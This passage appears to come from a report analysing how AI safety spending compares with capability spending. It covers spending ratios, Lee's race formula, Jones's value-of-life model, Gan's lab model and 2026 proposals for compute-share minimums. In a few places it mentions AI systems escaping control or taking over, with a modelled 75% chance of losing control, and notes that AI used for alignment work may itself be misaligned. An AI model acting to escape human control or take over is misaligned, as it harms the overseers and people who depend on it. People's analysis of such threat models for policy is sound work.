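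| Figure someone might use for safety | What it covers | $410 billion divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Philanthropic AI safety grants, 2025 | 820 to 1 |
| $611 million | Donations to candidates, political groups and safety organisations | About 670 to 1 |
| Nearly $3 billion | Weiss-Blatt's map: past grants, transfers and projected commitments | About 137 to 1 |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project's figure for past spending | About 69 to 1 |
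| $43.7 billion | The same, plus public pledges | About 9 to 1 |

Only the first row uses one-year figures for both sides of the ratio. A critic of the safety movement who used the last row would make the same mistake as a campaigner who divides $1.78 trillion of AI investment by one year of grants.

### How to state a ratio

The unmarked cell, 56 to 1, answers the more useful question, because it compares research with research. But it relies on guesses about how companies divide their costs, and a speaker who quotes it will have trouble defending it. The 820 to 1 comparison is cruder, but readers can check both of its inputs against published figures. It is fair to use as long as the sentence makes clear that one side is grants and the other is mostly buildings and equipment:

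In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had capital spending of about $410 billion, much of it on data centres for AI. Philanthropic funders committed about $500 million that year to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, which gives a ratio of about 820 to 1.

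## Does a lopsided ratio show that safety is underfunded?

A lopsided ratio doesn't by itself show that safety is underfunded. A ratio of 56 to 1 or 820 to 1 compares two budgets, and whether the smaller one is too small depends on what more money would achieve. The ratio does matter if safety research has to reach some point before capabilities do, because it is then a good reason to expect a little extra safety money to help a lot. But the best-known calculation of how much society should spend on AI safety doesn't use a ratio.

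### What the argument assumes

People who quote a ratio often go straight from "safety gets very little compared with capabilities" to "safety should get more". That step needs at least three premises:

- More capable AI creates dangers that safety work can reduce.
- More money would produce more useful safety work, even after subtracting any help it gives to capabilities.
- The work would be worth more than whatever else the money could buy.

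A lopsided ratio doesn't show that safety is underfunded. Builders in a large city may spend a thousand times as much as its fire brigade, but the city decides whether the brigade needs more engines by looking at how many buildings burn down and whether another engine would have saved them.

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee compares US military spending of about $800 billion a year with the roughly $100 million the world spent on AI alignment, which is 8,000 times less. Lee argues that anyone who accepts these budgets must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. If military risk is equivalent to at most an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, AI risk would have to be no more than 0.001%. The median forecasts of AI risk that Lee cites range from about 2% among people with strong forecasting records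 to 12% among AI experts.

One reader called this a non sequitur, since the right ratio of spending on two problems need not match the ratio of their risks. Another said the budgets should be compared by what an extra dollar achieves in each case. Lee replied that the difference in effectiveness would have to be enormous to justify the current budgets. Lee argued that if there is even a 50% chance that extra AI safety money works as well as extra military money, it is at least half as effective on average. The inference is correct, but a sceptic wouldn't accept the 50% figure.

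### If safety has to keep pace

Lee defends the letter with a better argument, that alignment and capabilities are in a race. If they are, capability spending is part of the problem, and the objection that safety spending should depend on the problem alone no longer applies. Doubling safety spending should then have a similar effect to halving capability spending.

Lee doesn't write this as an equation, but it is easy to do. Suppose safety research needs an amount of progress P to make dangerous AI safe, and capability research needs an amount Q to build it. With yearly spending of N on safety and D on capabilities, let yearly progress be Nᵃ for safety and Dᵇ for capabilities. Safety gets there first if P / Nᵃ is less than Q / Dᵇ, or

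Nᵃ / Dᵇ > P / Q.

If a and b are equal, only the ratio of N to D matters, and doubling N is as good as halving D. If capabilities respond twice as strongly to money (b = 2a), safety spending has to quadruple to do as much good as halving capability spending. Lee accepts that the tradeoff could be this unfavorable but thinks the argument still holds.

It does survive, because the budgets are so unequal. With $500 million of philanthropic safety money and $410 billion of capital spending for 2025, another $1 billion for safety would triple N. For the same effect, the four companies would have to cut D by $273 billion if a and b are equal, or by about $173 billion if b is twice a. Even if the extra $1 billion attracted another $1 billion to capabilities, D would rise by only a quarter of a percent.

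The argument's weak point is that nobody knows P / Q. If making AI safe is much easier than making it powerful, safety could win the race at a spending ratio of 820 to 1. If making AI safe takes several generations, as Malo Bourgon told senators it plausibly might, safety would probably lose even at 1 to 1. So the race argument gives a reason to think more safety money would help, but it can't show whether safety is ahead or how much money would be enough.

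Diminishing returns also complicate the exchange of doubling for halving. In Gan's model of a lab, half of what the lab learns about safety comes from its ordinary work and needs no dedicated computing. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s, which starts at 5% of the lab's computing. The speed of learning, relative to the start, is

y = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%).

Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only a fifth. Halving capability research lengthens the dangerous period only from 18 months to 22.1, because progress in capabilities depends on the square root of computing too, and the lab keeps adding chips.

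These formulas allow a direct test of Lee's claim. By the end of the period, a lab that doubles its safety share has done the equivalent of 21.7 months of safety learning at its original rate, and a lab that halves capability research has done 22.1 months. The match is partly luck, because Gan assumed the square roots and the even split. Doubling safety takes 5% of the lab's computing, while halving capability research means moving 25% of it to something else.

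### Expensive chips and a small field

A common objection to the ratio is that data centres cost more than research staff. A university may spend far more on its particle physicists than on its philosophers, but that doesn't mean the philosophers are short of money. If safety research mostly needs people and capability research mostly needs chips, safety could be well funded even when the ratio is very lopsided.

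This objection works well against the 820 to 1 ratio but less well against 56 to 1, which compares research with research. It also depends on safety researchers already having the chips they need. Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power partly supports this. But OpenAI's managers reportedly turned down many of the Superalignment team's requests for more computing power, which is better evidence of a shortage than any ratio.

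It is harder to say whether a small field could use much more money. "It is not clear to me how to buy AI safety," one of Lee's readers wrote. Lee compared the situation to a military that learns its enemies have drone swarms that no known defence can stop. Experts would disagree about what to try, Lee argued, but the government wouldn't cut the defence budget. The reader answered that the government would still need competent people with concrete plans, and that only plans can be turned into a budget. Lee then suggested spending the money on better network security at AI labs, promising but expensive safety measures, university grants, and a reserve to compensate people and businesses if AI had to be shut down suddenly.

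Donors have committed much more money since then, but this shows only that recipients accepted it. The $500 million given in 2025 comes to about $450,000 for each of the 1,100 people in Stephen McAleese's headcount, some of whom work for companies and don't need grants. If the field grows by a quarter in 2026, the expected $1.8 billion would come to about $1.3 million per person. Multi-year grants and computing costs explain some of the increase, but a shortage of people would also leave funding growing much faster than staff.

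AI may loosen this limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect advanced AI systems to be useful for alignment research, so a lab could spend safety money on computing without first training thousands of researchers. The field could then absorb more money, but it would depend on AI systems that may themselves be misaligned.

### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

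Another reader told Lee that spending more on safety would obviously accelerate AI development. The standard example is training models on human ratings, which also made the models easier to sell.

The race formula shows how bad this side effect would have to be. Suppose that each extra dollar of safety spending also advances capabilities as much as k dollars of ordinary capability spending. The extra dollar still improves safety's position as long as

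k < (a / b) × (D / N).

With equal returns and a ratio of 56 to 1, a dollar of safety work would do net harm only if it advanced capabilities more than $56 of capability work would. If capabilities respond twice as strongly to money as safety does, the limit is $28. Lopsided spending therefore makes the average safety project fairly easy to defend. Lifland and colleagues assume that when a lab puts 25% of its computing into safety, the side effects advance capabilities as much as putting another 5% into capabilities would. That makes k one fifth, far below either limit.

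But an average can hide a few very large exceptions. Anyone who thinks that training on human ratings made the chatbot industry possible could argue that this research had a k in the hundreds, because it cost little compared with the investment that followed. The formula also applies only to a race. Lee concedes that the relative spending on safety and capabilities would no longer matter in the same way if governments were ready to stop capability research altogether.

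### A third of research budgets

No target follows from any of these arguments. The best-known target is a third of AI research budgets, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked for in their 2024 *Science* paper.

They give three reasons for doing more safety research. First, problems such as making AI systems honest or understanding how they work inside won't go away as companies train bigger models, so they need dedicated research. Second, researchers have done comparatively little of that work (an estimated 1 to 3% of publications), so more of it could bring progress. Third, the possible harm is severe enough to justify an effort comparable to that on capabilities.

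These are reasons for a large increase, but not for a third in particular, since they would also support a fifth or a half. The target also covers more than preventing catastrophe, since it includes what Gan summarises as "safety and ethical use". A company could partly meet the target by relabelling product testing.

The one-third target is ambitious. On the middle estimate for 2025, the leading AI companies spent $45 billion on research. A third of that is $15 billion, roughly 75 times the estimated $200 million they spent on safety teams. At $600,000 per researcher, $15 billion would pay for 25,000 people, compared with about 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's count. Companies could reach a third quickly only by moving computing to safety work or by defining safety broadly.

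### Starting from the value of a life

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) doesn't compare the two budgets. It starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not the price of any particular person's life.

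If AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. American GDP per person is around $85,000, so this is more than a year's output. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the catastrophe might happen, it comes to roughly 5 to 10% of income a year.

No programme would remove the whole risk, so the figure has to shrink according to how well the spending works. Jones's quick estimate multiplies three numbers. The value of a remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000), the risk is 1%, and a 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level. With s as the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk,

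s / (1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In the full model's baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones gets an optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the optimum falls to 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain inputs. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP. The optimum was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

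Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP on AI safety, or more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly 400 times the $800 million that donors, governments and company safety teams spent worldwide in 2025, according to the middle estimates. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* gives a range of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, which is meant to cover 1 to 8% of GDP. But if 1% is $290 billion, 8% is about $2.3 trillion, so the top of the range is too low.

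Jones's formula doesn't include capability spending, so the argument doesn't depend on the "two thousand to one" ratio. If the world halved its spending on capabilities and the risk stayed at 1%, Jones's answer would stay the same. If the risk fell, the answer would usually fall too, but because of the lower risk, not the changed ratio.

The most obvious criticism is that nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes. Jones acknowledges the uncertainty, but the simulations draw this number evenly from a range between no effect and almost complete effectiveness. The 8.1% average depends on that choice rather than on any record of what safety research has achieved.

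The baseline also seems to conflict with the $10 million figure. The table below uses Jones's own assumptions to compare what ten years of spending would cost each American with what the reduction in risk would be worth at $10 million a life. It leaves out economic growth and discounting.

| Spending each year for ten years | Cost per person | Value if the risk is 1% | Value if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
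| 1% of GDP | $8,500 | About $3,350 | About $16,700 |
| 15.8% of GDP | About $134,000 | About $33,300 | About $167,000 |

At the paper's baseline risk of 1%, both programmes cost more than they are worth. Jones gets a different answer, apparently because the model includes the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of the cost in lost consumption. By the table's arithmetic, spending 1% of GDP a year breaks even at a risk of about 2.5%. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, spending 1% of GDP is still justified if it works as well as Jones assumes.

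A commenter on the forum post made a different criticism. Some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, so a government willing to pay $10 million per life could save 2,000 times as many people there. The post's writer agreed but thought Jones was addressing governments, which already use the $10 million figure for their own citizens. That is a good defence of the method, because the question is whether AI risk meets the standard that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution, but it doesn't show that AI safety is the best use of the money.

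Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. The tax would also make capability research more expensive, so it would change both sides of the ratio.

### Minimum shares of computing

Proposals in 2026 mostly set targets for computing rather than money. In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that the American government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing for customers and 25% for safety. That leaves 5% for capability research, a capability-to-safety ratio of 1 to 5. In July, the ratio for Anthropic's research computing was about 16 to 1.

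A company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on the computing set aside for safety, and most of the code, to prevent arguments about what counts as safety. It could still use that computing for capability research, but it would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and would rise once the rules worked. But companies may keep their best models and methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less useful.

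Lifland and colleagues don't think a fixed share is the best rule. It gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather slow down later, as AI becomes more dangerous and more useful for safety research. They would eventually prefer a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. In their example the limit averages about 1% a month, which they call "enormously high" compared with aviation standards. But a risk limit relies on the assessors' judgement, whereas auditors can check a share of computing.

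Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, put more emphasis on slowing down in November. They illustrate their plan with two invented breakdowns of a company's computing:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |

A 15% cap on capability computing from January 2027 would lower the ratio of capability research to other research from 16:1 to 1.7:1. But about 70% of the computing taken from capability research would go to customers, and only about 15% to other research. Most of the expected benefit comes from delay. Dean and Larsen estimate that the cap would postpone an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so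 governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

Dean and Larsen treat doubtful cases much as Westover and Sheffield do, counting any work that helps capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Some valuable safety research would therefore have to compete with model training for the capped 15%.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) makes a weaker proposal. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The 205 points seem to come from comparing the worst AI and nuclear disasters. An AI-assisted theft in 2026 did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage when the best public model scored 169, and Chernobyl cost about $700 billion. If danger doubles every 5 points, as ptd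 assumes, it would be about 150 times greater at 205 than at 169, which would raise the damage from AI to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison has a further problem. Nuclear companies know which pumps and containment walls a plant needs, so the 25% is what it costs to build to a standard. AI companies have no comparable standard for controlling a superhuman system, and spending 25% of their computing wouldn't create one.

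The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would make any shift in resources depend on risk. It proposes defining which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Companies that passed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or safety research. Companies below the threshold could keep their current ratio, however lopsided.

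Any of these rules needs precise terms, which OpenAI's 20% pledge lacked, and someone to check the numbers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants companies to start by publishing audited reports of how they use their computing power. Without a complete record, a company could follow the rule on the chips that auditors see and break it on others.

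American law is another obstacle. The AI Futures Project points out that no federal statute mentions how companies allocate computing power. A president could try emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct some industrial production, but nobody has used either to slow a technology. A binding minimum would probably require a new law.

### Who gives up the computing?

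A lab can lower its capability-to-safety ratio by taking computing from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares these two options. The model's lab starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, so its ratio is 10 to 1. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. If the lab proceeds at full speed, the chance of losing control of AI during that period is 75% in the model.

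A regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe but limits how much service customers can lose. Gan's main case allows a loss of 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If only customers give up computing, and the lab keeps its shares constant, the safety share can rise to 14.8%. The ratio then falls to 3.4 to 1 with no delay to capabilities. Doing more of the safety research early reduces the risk further, because the lab can use what it learns for longer. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

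Taking the computing from capability research reduces risk by more. For the same increase in safety computing, the reduction is 25% larger, mainly because researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. But it also delays the day when the lab finishes its capability research and can give those chips to customers. Gan measures both options by how much they reduce danger for each unit of service that customers lose:

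| What happens to research chips afterwards | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| All of them can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None of them can | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If the chips can all switch to serving customers, finishing early is valuable, so taking safety computing from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. Otherwise, a delay matters little and capability research is the better source. Safety computing should come only from customers if they would end up with more than 63.5% of the lab's computing, and partly from capability research if they would end up with less. A regulator who accepts a larger loss of service should also take more from capability research, because each further chip taken from customers does more harm when they have fewer left.

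The risk figures come from an example by Lifland and colleagues, who were highly uncertain about them, so 51% isn't a forecast. Gan also assumes that one lab obeys the rules perfectly, that rivals matter only through a 12-month limit on delays, and that the danger ends when the lab reaches its final level of capability. If safety research also speeds up capabilities, it is harder to predict which allocations are feasible for the regulator.

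Gan also applies the model to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That research share is well above both the 50% in the main case and the 64% at which the answer changes. For such a lab, capability research is the cheaper source of safety computing even if customers could later use every chip.
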